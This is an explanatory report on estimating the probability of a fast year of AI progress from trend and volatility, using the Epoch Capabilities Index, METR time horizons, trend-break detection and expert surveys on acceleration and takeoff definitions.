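# Estimating the probability of fast AI progress from its trend and variance

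## What trend and variance can say about a fast year

Forecasting fast AI progress means estimating the probability that AI capability, on a stated measure and over a stated period, will rise by much more than its trend implies. A period with such a rise is a fast-progress episode. For example, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests of AI models into one number, has lately risen by about 15 points a year, and a forecast of a fast year might estimate the probability that it rises by at least 30. The more familiar milestone forecast instead names a capability, such as an AI system that can do a month of a programmer's work, and predicts the date it will arrive.

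Some forecasters already make probabilistic forecasts of this kind. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, now at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, predicted the length of software task that the best AI model could complete half the time by the end of the year. According to Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. She raised her median to 24 hours because the recent pace might be faster, and put her 20th percentile at about 15 hours and her 80th at about 40. By early March a new model's measured result was around 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and she felt her forecast had been much too conservative.

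*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), describes the opposite outcome the year before. Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant AIs completing 8-hour tasks by August. By August, progress had instead been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jump.

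Planners care more about an unlikely fast year than a median one because the fast year is when their plans fail. Suppose a developer must finish a security upgrade before its models gain another 30 points, and the work takes eighteen months. At 15 points a year, the developer has two years and finishes in time. If the 30 points come in one year, the upgrade arrives six months late. The median forecast can be the same whether the chance of such a year is 1% or 15%, but a developer facing a 15% chance may well start earlier or hire more people. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, a study of cost trends in dozens of technologies, Farmer and Lafond (2015) argue that good plans need probabilities and that a single-number forecast can be dangerous if people take it too seriously.

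METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict many years of progress compressed into months once AI agents automate AI research, and that developers have identified this as something to monitor and prepare for. A fast year is already plausible in late 2026. METR spent August to October inside Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders must take a lot on trust. Anthropic's own safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", and Cotra, whom thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the METR report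 as showing that the company has already crossed it. Because a commitment like this depends on the pace of progress, a forecast date for a milestone does not show when the commitment will take effect.

### Two measures of capability

The ECI starts from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. A single benchmark soon becomes useless for long trends, because early models all score near zero on it and later ones near 100%. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore stitches 41 of them together. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who model the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

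$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big)$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks, fitting all the scores at once places even models that share no benchmark on one scale. Epoch AI sets the units arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. In theory, a gain of 10 points is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot fully capture a model's abilities. For example, Claude models scored above the fitted prediction on a coding benchmark, and several scored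 below it on a benchmark that involves images.

Claude Fable 5.2 set the latest record, 174, in November 2026, beating GPT-6 Astra's 169, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch estimates the recent trend at 14 points a year since late 2024. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives a figure of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, based on OpenAI's internal version of the index.

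The other measure, the time horizon, expresses capability as a length of task, counted in skilled human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed it. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and security to attempt most of its tasks, and averages the times of their successful attempts to get each task's length. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve for the chance of success against the logarithm of task length. The model's time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. GPT-5's is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). According to a METR note (2026) by one of the measure's main developers, the time horizon is the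 amount of serial human labour that a model can replace with a 50% success rate, and it is not precise. People often misread it as the time an AI can work unattended.

Time horizons grow by multiplication, which is why forecasters put them on a log scale. If a horizon goes from 1 hour to 4 in one year and from 4 to 16 in the next, it gains 3 hours and then 12, but it doubles twice in each year. An average of the gains in hours would mostly reflect the latest year, and so would any measure of their spread, whereas counting doublings gives every year equal weight. METR also found that exponential growth, which is a straight line on a log scale, fitted models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than linear growth in hours did. Greenblatt gives a doubling time of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, or roughly 1.7, 2.0 and 2.7 doublings a year.

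The two measures track each other fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. When the ECI launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. If that rate still holds, which it may not, a gain of 15 points in a year would multiply the time horizon by 8, and a gain of 30 points would multiply it by 64.

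How much a jump on either scale means is disputed. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that calling one model a leap and another a small step requires a scale on which each unit always represents the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for heat, and that no AI measure qualifies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that time horizons greatly overstate the length of real research task an AI can accomplish. The tasks can also run out. METR considered its measurements above 16 hours unreliable until *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated them. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added far longer and more open-ended tasks and that the exponential trend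 continued for some capabilities, but that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. A probability for a 30-point year is therefore about the index, and someone who wants to plan around it has to judge separately what 30 points would do in the world.

### Trend, volatility and accumulating shocks

Suppose an index gained 10, 14 and 18 points in three successive years. Its trend, or drift, is the average gain of 14 points a year. Its yearly volatility is the standard deviation of the gains around that trend. The deviations are −4, 0 and +4, and their squares add up to 32. Dividing by 2 (one less than the number of years, because the average comes from the same data) gives a variance of 16, so the volatility is the square root of 16, or 4 points.

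A tail probability is the chance of an outcome beyond a threshold far from the average. If yearly gains follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 14 and standard deviation 4, a gain of 22 is two standard deviations above the mean. The probability of a gain at least that large is about 2.3%, or one year in 44.

To go from separate years to a path, a forecaster needs some view of what happens after a surprise. In a random walk with drift each year's gain is the trend plus an independent random shock:

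$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

where $y_t$ is the level in year *t*, $\mu$ the trend and $n_t$ the shock. Nothing ever undoes a shock. Let the invented index stand at 100 and gain 18 in a year, 4 more than its trend. The random walk now expects 14 more, which would bring it to 132. A rival model, in which the index always falls back to a fixed straight line, expects 128, so that a slow year of 10 points follows the fast one. Farmer and Lafond compared the two approaches on the logarithm of technology costs, and the random walk forecast more accurately on average, especially over short periods.

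The spread of a random walk grows only with the square root of time, because independent shocks partly cancel. Over four years the invented index should gain 56 points, with a standard deviation of 8. Chance alone is therefore far more likely to double the pace for one year, which takes a surprise of 3.5 standard deviations, than for four years, which takes 7.

All of this treats the trend of 14 and the volatility of 4 as known, and three observations are a thin basis for either. A predictive distribution covers the next outcome while allowing for that ignorance as well as for the shocks. For a random walk with normal shocks Farmer and Lafond give it exactly. With *m* observed yearly gains, an estimated volatility $\hat K$ and a forecast $\tau$ years ahead, the forecast error divided by

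$$\hat K\sqrt{\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}}$$

follows a Student *t* distribution with *m* − 1 degrees of freedom, a bell-like curve whose tails are fatter the fewer the data. For the invented index one year ahead, the divisor is 4 × √(4/3), or about 4.6, and the chance of gaining 22 or more comes out at 11%. The data and the threshold have not changed, yet the probability is nearly five times the earlier 2.3%, purely because the forecaster has stopped pretending to know the trend and the volatility.

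### Three sources of uncertainty

No amount of past data can remove the uncertainty caused by random shocks. Even someone who knew the index's true trend and volatility exactly would not know whether it will rise 10 points next year or 18.

Unlike shocks, uncertainty about the parameters shrinks with more data. Uncertainty about the trend also grows faster than the effect of shocks as the forecast extends further ahead, because an error in the estimated trend repeats every year. In the invented example, if we treat the estimated variance of 16 as correct, shocks contribute 16 to the variance of a one-year forecast and the uncertain trend contributes about 5. For a three-year forecast they contribute 48 each, and for longer forecasts the uncertain trend contributes more.

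It is also uncertain whether progress follows a random walk with a constant trend and normal shocks. The formula for the predictive distribution assumes that it does, so the 11% doesn't include this uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives an idea of how large it is. Epoch fitted eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, to each of four measures of AI capability, and scored them on how well they predicted data not used in the fitting. On three of the measures, including the ECI and the log time horizon, the best fit used two separate lines, with a trend roughly two to three times as steep for "reasoning" models, which produce intermediate reasoning before they answer. But several other accelerating curves also did well on each measure, and Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. A forecaster therefore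 has to calculate the probability under more than one model and use judgement to decide how much weight to give each.

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which is higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted. There are three possible explanations. The trend may be unchanged and the score high by chance. The trend may always have been a little steeper than estimated. Or AI systems may have begun to speed up AI research, in which case a constant trend is the wrong model. Bogaart and colleagues mention that last possibility and add that the score is "just one data point".

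### One quantity behind both pace and spread

Trend and volatility, which this report has so far estimated separately, may be related. Among the 53 improving technologies that Farmer and Lafond studied, those that improved faster were also more erratic. The logarithm of the cost of hard disk drives fell by 0.58 a year with a volatility of 0.32; for American milk, both figures were about 0.02. A straight line fitted to all 53 explained 87% of the variation in volatility. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this in advance, but suggested that investment in technology may trade risk against return, or that faster improvement may amplify fluctuations. But they compared different technologies, and AI is a single technology with a short record.

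Still, a single quantity, such as the number of research breakthroughs in a typical year, could make AI progress both faster on average and more variable. It is unclear whether evidence for such a quantity should raise the estimated chance of a jump. A higher value would move the average closer to the threshold and widen the spread, which would make a jump more likely. But the forecaster has already used the observed average and spread, so adjusting the estimate for their common cause may count the same evidence twice.

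The forecaster first defines the event, decides which trend currently holds, and estimates the mean and variance to get a first probability. The forecaster then considers whether a shared cause should change that probability, chooses a shape for the tail, and checks that shape against past jumps. Finally, the forecaster allows for AI that speeds up AI research, then tests the stated probability against what happens.

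## Defining the episode so that it can be forecast

This example again uses the invented index, with a trend of 14 points a year and a volatility of 4, both treated as exact. The chance of a fast year is 16% if "fast" means a gain of 18 points, 2.3% if it means 22, and about 0.1% if it means 26. The chance also depends on the length of the window. A pace of 22 points a year has an 8% chance of appearing over six months (11 points), a 2.3% chance over one year and only a 0.2% chance over two years (44 points). The forecaster also has to fix the dates. If the gain of 22 may come in any one of the next three calendar years, its chance is nearly 7%, and higher still if the twelve months may begin on any day.

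A threshold can be absolute, such as 22 points, or relative, such as 8 points above the current trend. On the invented index, these are currently the same. If the trend rises to 18 points a year, the chance of gaining at least 22 points rises from 2.3% to 16%, while the relative threshold moves up to 26 and the chance of reaching it stays at 2.3%. The developer who must finish a security upgrade before models gain another 30 points needs an absolute threshold. A relative threshold suits someone who wants to know how far to trust the trend, but it needs a stated baseline. In Epoch's best-fitting description of the ECI, for example, reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as earlier models did. If the recent pace is 14 points a year, "a threefold acceleration" could mean 42 points a year measured from the recent pace, or between 14 and 21 measured from the earlier one, which might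 already have happened.

The choice of measure can change the probability even when one person makes all the estimates. An older forecast, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, defines takeoff as the passage from AI that could readily do 20% of some set of tasks to AI that could do all of them. The author gave a chance of about 25% that this would take less than a year for cognitive tasks across the world economy, and about 10% for the tasks of AI research and development alone. The economy-wide figure is higher because the author expects AI to automate AI research before the rest of the economy. By the time AI can do 20% of the economy's tasks, it would already be speeding up its own development, so the remaining 80% would follow sooner.

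A broad measure also tends to move more smoothly than a narrow one. If 16 skills each had a volatility of 8 points and varied independently, their average would have a volatility of only 2. AI skills tend to improve together, so averaging reduces volatility much less in practice, but a single coding test should still fluctuate more than an index of 41 benchmarks.

### A threefold acceleration before 2029

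In August 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make and judge forecasts, put a carefully worded event to 18 people in a pilot survey. The event concerns effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. Respondents gave the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least the factor by which it grew in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. With $E_t$ for effective compute at time *t*, the condition is

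$$\log\frac{E_{t+2}}{E_t}\;\ge\;\log\frac{E_{2024}}{E_{2018}}$$

METR compares an early model with a later, better one by asking how many times the early model's compute a team would have needed to match the later model using the algorithms available when the early model was built. The team gets about three months to adapt to the larger scale. If the later model used twice the compute, and its algorithms needed half as much compute for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

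"Three times faster" refers to growth in the logarithm of effective compute, which is easy to overlook. Suppose, for illustration, that effective compute used to grow eightfold a year. Three years of that growth in one year would multiply it by 8 × 8 × 8, or 512. Someone who took "three times faster" to mean 24-fold growth would be forecasting a much smaller increase.

It is also hard to say when two very different models perform equally well. Earlier research mostly used perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but perplexity misses improvements that developers make after the main training run, including those behind reasoning models. The pilot therefore used a hypothetical panel of experts, who would judge the models' relative economic value from benchmarks and other investigations. Economic value is closer to what planners care about, but without a real panel, people in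 2029 could reasonably disagree about whether the event had happened.

Eight of the respondents were what METR calls domain experts, and all eight had some experience forecasting AI trends. One had a doctorate in computer science, another had a master's degree in a relevant area, and three more had done machine learning research. METR cautions that these eight do not represent AI experts in general. The other ten respondents were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments or on a public forecasting site.

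The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups thought that a large acceleration in physical compute was unlikely, and that improvements made after the main training run were the component most likely to speed up.

Respondents then gave the probability again on the assumption that AI had achieved various results. If AI outdid human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' rose only to 20.5%. METR concludes that such a result would resolve most of the disagreement between the groups. Taken at face value, the experts' figure oddly implies that they would learn almost nothing about acceleration from this result. With eight people, though, a median can stay still while individual answers move a good deal, so it is probably unwise to rely on it much. Better-than-human scores on RE-Bench,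 a set of day-long machine learning tasks, would have given either group little new information, because many respondents already expected them by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts surveyed thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

Part of the gap between 20% and 8% may come from people picturing different events. METR found signs in the written explanations that some participants had interpreted the concepts differently. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability, while the superforecasters were split on whether it did. The two groups also expected very different consequences. For each of four extreme events, including world energy consumption doubling or halving within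 a year, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained when both groups assumed that the acceleration had occurred.

METR also informally describes the event as seeing as much progress every year as in the three years from before ChatGPT to GPT-5, which adds another possible reading. The formal question uses a baseline of 2018 to 2024. If AI improved faster in the later period, the informal version requires faster progress, and a respondent who had it in mind would have given a lower probability.

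### Which definitions a gradual rise would meet

AI progress could speed up over several years until it reaches three times its old pace, without any model being far ahead of the one before. This would meet the METR and FRI definition if the tripled pace lasted for two years, ending before 2029. It would more easily meet the definition used by the research organisation Forethought, which is three years of progress in one, because the tripled pace would need to last only twelve months. Forethought's probabilities for such a year depend on how strongly AI speeds up AI research.

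Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defines takeoff speed by world output instead of a measure of AI. AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI, quotes his definition, under which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast if the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, which is far outside modern experience. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier classified takeoffs by how long they last: decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. A takeoff that is fast by Christiano's definition could therefore be moderate by Bostrom's.

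Christiano put the probability of a fast takeoff, by his definition, at about 30%. He had meant to set a threshold that no historical episode had crossed. Another participant in the same online debate pointed to a dataset on world output with two comparable accelerations, roughly around the agricultural revolution. Christiano doubted the numbers but accepted that he had probably been wrong about the historical record. One forecaster in these debates put the probability of a fast takeoff at 70% in the intuitive sense of the term, and at about 85% by Christiano's definition.

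Whether a gradual rise passes that test depends on how large AI's share of the economy is when growth takes off. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues that AI could develop gradually and still have little effect on total output until just before it became transformative. The statistics would then show a one-year doubling with no four-year doubling before it. A reply to it gives a case where this does not happen. Suppose AI can fully replace human labour, so that world output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output, which takes the total from 2 to 4 times human output. Over the four years before that, AI output grew from almost nothing to 100% of human output. This nearly doubled the total, and ordinary growth in human output carried it past a full doubling, so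 the takeoff counts as slow.

If AI output grows tenfold a year instead, the same arithmetic gives the opposite answer, a fast takeoff. The first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output, and in the four years before that AI has added just 12.5% to the total. Yet AI output grows at a constant rate in both cases, without a jump.

AI Impacts' study of past technologies counts a discontinuity as large when a single step brings as much progress as a century of the earlier trend, so a gradual rise could never qualify. In a technology that improves by 1% a year, a century's progress is a factor of 2.7, which one good invention might deliver. On the ECI, at 14 points a year, a century's progress would be 1,400 points, whereas the record has risen by 44 points from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Fable 5.2. A threshold set in years of past progress is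 therefore very demanding in a field that already moves quickly, and this one is of little use for forecasting next year's AI progress.

### A surge on one measure, a steady rise on another

Researchers can describe the same data as showing explosive or gradual progress. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) contrast two patterns in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. In a crashing wave, AI quickly goes from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always succeeding. In a rising tide, success rates improve more gradually on both short and long tasks.

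Their tasks come from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. The team kept tasks for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time, and had GPT-5 write realistic examples of each. Forty-one models released between June 2023 and August 2025 produced answers. Workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation then rated them without being told that an AI had written them. An answer succeeded if the worker thought a manager would accept it without edits. The July 2026 version of the paper has 60,845 ratings, and fits its trend to the best models of each period with the curve

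$$\Pr(\text{success})=\sigma(\alpha+\delta R+\beta\log_{10}T)$$

Here *T* is the time a person needs for the task, *R* is the model's release date in years, and $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI formula. The slope $\beta$ measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and $\delta$ measures the improvement with each later year of release.

On this evidence, the length of task that models can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, which is faster than METR's time horizons grew over the same years. But the success rate on tasks of a given length rises by only about 8 to 10 percentage points a year. Both figures come from one fitted curve. The number of doublings a year is

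$$\frac{\delta}{|\beta|\log_{10}2}$$

so a flatter curve gives more doublings for the same $\delta$. Mertens and colleagues estimate $\beta$ at −0.27, against −1.08 when they refit the original time-horizon data. Their doubling time implies that $\delta$ is about 0.36. With the steeper slope, the same $\delta$ would give a doubling time of almost 11 months. Alternatively, one can hold the growth in task length fixed and start from a task on which a model succeeds half the time. A year later it succeeds 59% of the time on the flat curve and 81% on the steep one.

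Raising the quality standard makes progress look faster on one measure and slower on the other. If only answers of superior quality count as successes, the doubling time for task length shortens to 1.6 months, but the time it takes to halve the failure rate lengthens from 2.2–2.8 years to 3.2–4.5 years. Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure speed by the change in success rates, because a small shift in an almost flat curve can produce an extremely short doubling time.

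MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* (2026), the research group's announcement of the first version in April, describes crashing waves as "the exception, not the rule". That seems too strong for work in general. Each example fitted into a prompt of about 150 words, and the models had to answer in no more than 700. This format excludes work that involves opening files, using software or going back and forth with other people, which may be just where errors build up over a long task. The paper does address some other explanations for its flat slope. Dropping the shortest tasks from the time-horizon data leaves the slope there at −0.99. Workers' estimates of task length would have to be off by an implausible factor of 5.5 at the median to account for the difference. The difference is also not simply between software and other jobs,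 since the slope for computer and mathematical occupations is −0.29.

On this study's fitted trend, task length more than quadruples every six months, so an event defined as a quadrupling in half a year would only continue the trend. A 20-point rise in the success rate within a year, by contrast, would require progress at least twice as fast as usual.

### Thirty points in twelve months

A fast year can usefully be defined as one in which the highest ECI score of any model rises by at least 30 points in the twelve months after a date fixed in advance. That is about double the trend of 14 to 15 points a year. The threshold stays at 30 even if the trend later changes.

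The starting date matters because the record moves in steps. Claude Fable 5.2 raised it from 169 to 174 in November 2026. If the window opens just after that release, the record must reach 204 a year later, when the trend alone would bring it to 188 or 189. It would have to reach only 199 if the window opened the day before the release. The starting and ending scores should also come from the same edition of the index, since Epoch fits all the models together and new results can change old scores.

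The survey's 20% and 8% can't be used to estimate the probability of this event. If the ECI rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, three times the recent trend for two years would be at least 84 points, which is much harder to reach than 30 in one year. But the survey's baseline ends in early 2024, before reasoning models, when progress was slower. Three times that pace may be only 28 to 42 points over two years, and the ECI's current trend would already produce 28 to 30 in the same time.

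The 30-point-year definition covers a broad range of abilities, and anyone can check it against published scores without convening a panel. It treats a single large jump and a steady climb the same, which suits a planner who has to be ready by the time models reach a certain level of capability. It leaves out models that a developer uses internally and nobody has scored publicly. A large advance in one field, such as finding security flaws, might barely move an index that combines 41 benchmarks, even if that advance were the most dangerous event of the year.

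The threshold would also miss some important accelerations. Three years at 25 points each would add 75 points, compared with 42 to 45 on trend, yet none would count as a fast year. A burst of 20 points in four months followed by eight slow months might not count either. Conversely, if new benchmarks emphasise the skills that developers are currently training hardest, such as coding, the index can gain 30 points and the year would count as fast even though other abilities improved at their old pace.

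## Deciding whether the trend has changed or only fluctuated

A forecaster has to decide what the trend was before computing volatility. A second invented index gained 6, 8 and 7 points in three successive years and then 13, 15 and 14. If the pace never really changed and the last three years were lucky, the trend is the average of all six years, 10.5 points, and the volatility is 3.9. If the pace doubled for good after the third year (a trend break), the trend is now 14 points and the volatility is only 1, because every year was within a point of the average for its own half.

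Assuming normal shocks and treating the estimates as exact, the probability of a gain of at least 20 points next year is 0.8% if the fast years were noise. If they were a break in the trend, it is practically zero, because 20 is then six standard deviations above the new trend. A forecaster who adopts the new trend of 14 but keeps the volatility of 3.9 gets 6.4%, eight times the higher of these two probabilities. This is a mistake because it counts the same three years twice, once in raising the average and again in widening the spread around it. Someone who can't choose between the explanations can weight the two probabilities by how plausible each explanation is, but the result can't exceed 0.8%.

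If the trend has broken, a 20-point gain is more likely than that near-zero probability, because a pace that has doubled once might jump again. If the pace has a 5% chance each year of rising by another 7 points, the chance of a 20-point gain is about 4%, almost all of it from a possible new break. One break in six years is far too little evidence to tell whether 5% is right.

### Evidence for a break in 2024

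In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight curves to test whether AI progress has left its earlier trend. It used the ECI, the time horizon, and two indexes it built, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code under tight restrictions. Epoch scored the curves on the ECI by expanding-window cross-validation, fitting each curve to data up to June 2024, predicting the later scores, then adding one observation at a time and repeating. The main measure of accuracy was the root mean square error over the six months after each cutoff, a period Epoch had chosen in advance.

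Frequent releases can look like fast progress, so Epoch repeated the analysis with scores interpolated to a daily series and with different rules for choosing models, and reached broadly the same conclusions. The two separate lines that predicted best on three of the measures differ in height as well as slope, because reasoning models arrived with a one-off jump in performance. A forecaster can treat the jump as a shock, which raises the volatility estimate, and include the steeper slope in the trend, without counting the same progress twice.

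A single straight line fit the WeirdML scores best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in recent training. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a break in the trend. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Checkable answers suit reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, and Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

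Epoch is uncertain about the growth rate because, when it dropped observations one at a time, several accelerating curves fit best often enough to count as about equally good. The choice of curve affects the estimated probability of a 30-point year. A straight line for reasoning models implies that next year's gain will resemble last year's, whereas an exponential or hyperbolic curve through ECI scores implies a larger one. The two lines also benefit from hindsight, because nobody could have drawn a line through reasoning models before OpenAI released its first, o1-preview, in September 2024. Epoch's result is good evidence that a break occurred, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted it.

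Spotting a break soon after it begins might be more realistic. Ho and colleagues built a detector that uses the capability scores behind the ECI. It fits a line with one bend to the frontier models' scores, places the bend where it best fits the data, and flags an acceleration if the slope after the bend exceeds the slope before it by a set factor, such as 2. To test the detector, they simulated capability growth that speeds up at a known date while benchmarks get harder at a steady rate. Each simulated model was scored on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the detector used only those scores.

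With moderate noise, the detector caught a doubling of the pace within two to three months if all models sped up. Catching a speed-up of four or eight times took nearly as long. Noise affected detection time much more than the size of the speed-up did. When Ho and colleagues raised noise from half the baseline level to four times the baseline level, detection took about four times as long.

The detector also raised false alarms in 38% of simulations with no acceleration, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and length of the data series. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the pace has just doubled. Even if the detector never missed a real doubling, an alarm would raise that chance only to about 23%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate. A single record score, such as Claude Fable 5.2's 174, is even weaker evidence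 of acceleration.

On real data, the detector found a bend in April 2024, where the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 apart in the paper's units and 20 points apart on the ECI, so the slopes correspond to about 8 and 16 ECI points a year. The slope rose by a factor of 1.95, slightly too little to trigger an alarm set at a factor of 2. The bend comes five months before o1-preview, possibly because the fitted line can bend but not jump, so it has to steepen early to reach the reasoning models' scores. Something else could also have sped up progress before then.

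### How METR's doubling time depends on the starting date

In January 2026 METR (2026) moved its time-horizon estimates to a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1. The doubling times it reported then, with the growth per year that each implies, were:

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
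| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

A year in which the time horizon doubles four times, growing 16-fold, is slightly below average on the trend since 2024 but has more than twice the average number of doublings on the trend since 2019. Newer estimates of the doubling time over the longer periods are almost the same as the earlier ones. Dror Poleg, who charts METR's results up to April 2026, gives a doubling time of about 188 days for the whole period and about 129 days since 2023.

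A forecaster who starts the trend in 2024 because the points after it look steep will probably overstate the trend, since even pure noise looks steep from some starting points. The detector also chooses its bend from the data, placing it wherever the fit is best, which may explain some of its false alarms.

The choice of tasks also affects the estimated trend. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 on the new ones, although the two estimates used slightly different sets of models. The revision made progress look about a quarter faster even though AI itself had not changed.

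Most of the longer tasks also have no human timings, so METR relies on estimates of how long they would take. If those estimates are too high, the latest models seem to handle longer tasks than they really do, and the 2025 acceleration was smaller than it appears. It was larger if the estimates are too low. METR acknowledges this problem in its January note on the limits of the measure. The problem matters less for the long-run trend, because the tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length and even a sizeable error at the long end would barely change the doubling time.

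Equal multiples of the time horizon also probably don't represent equal gains in ability. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) instead fitted a flexible curve, using 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and found that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Within the 2-to-30-minute range, a model's horizon could double several times with little improvement in ability.

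That could create a false acceleration, but it probably doesn't explain the recent one. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, the rescaled abilities almost coincided with METR's estimates. They also don't dispute the exponential growth. But they warn that longer tasks may include another unusually flat or steep stretch, so a future bend in METR's chart might reflect the tasks rather than the pace of AI.

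### Exponential, faster than exponential or levelling off

A trend can also change gradually. Time horizons that double every four months are growing exponentially, but if each doubling takes less time than the last, growth is superexponential, or faster than exponential.

Jacob Hilton, who works on AI safety, argued after GPT-5's release that it was unreasonable to put more than about 5% weight on a superexponential fit to METR's measurements. He agreed that the trend had been steeper over the past year than over the past five. But the latest models were all reasoning models, and developers had only just begun to scale up the reinforcement learning used to train them. Compute for a new method can grow very fast from a small base. Once the method uses about as much compute as older kinds of training, its compute can grow only as fast as theirs, and the trend should fall back towards the five-year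 one. Another new technique might cause another temporary speed-up, but Hilton did not think the shape of this one showed how often they occur.

Hilton also had a theoretical reason to expect exponential growth. An AI that trains on tasks twice as long gets feedback half as often, so doubling the time horizon should take about twice as much compute. If compute grows exponentially, the horizon should too. He advised using the past year's trend to forecast one year ahead and the past five years' trend to forecast five years ahead, with wide error bars on the slope.

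A member of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the fast-progress scenario *AI 2027*, mostly agreed with Hilton about the data. The group expects superexponential growth for conceptual reasons. It argues that moving from one-hour to ten-hour programming tasks often takes much more planning and error correction, but an AI that can make steady progress for a million years should need hardly any new skill to continue for ten million. Hilton was not persuaded, because a ten-million-year project would still require someone to combine ten intricate million-year projects.

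Another participant argued that an AI better than humans at everything would have an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. Hilton replied that no complex system is perfectly reliable. If an AI succeeds at 99% of million-year tasks, its chance of completing ten in a row is lower, about 90% if the failures are independent. Both arguments concern horizons so far beyond present measurements that the data can't settle them.

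In 2026 Hilton began to doubt his own position because of AI's progress in mathematics. He quotes the AI researcher Noam Brown, who noticed that the problems AI could solve took human mathematicians about ten times longer each year: five seconds, then a minute, then ten minutes, then 100 minutes for problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Brown expected from that trend that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a few famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize, perhaps in 2028, but he says it happened much sooner. Hilton says that a careful study confirming this acceleration would be substantial evidence against his earlier argument. He also notes that solved problems are a biased sample, since people don't hear about the many failed attempts, and that Epoch's mathematics index shows no acceleration over the same period.

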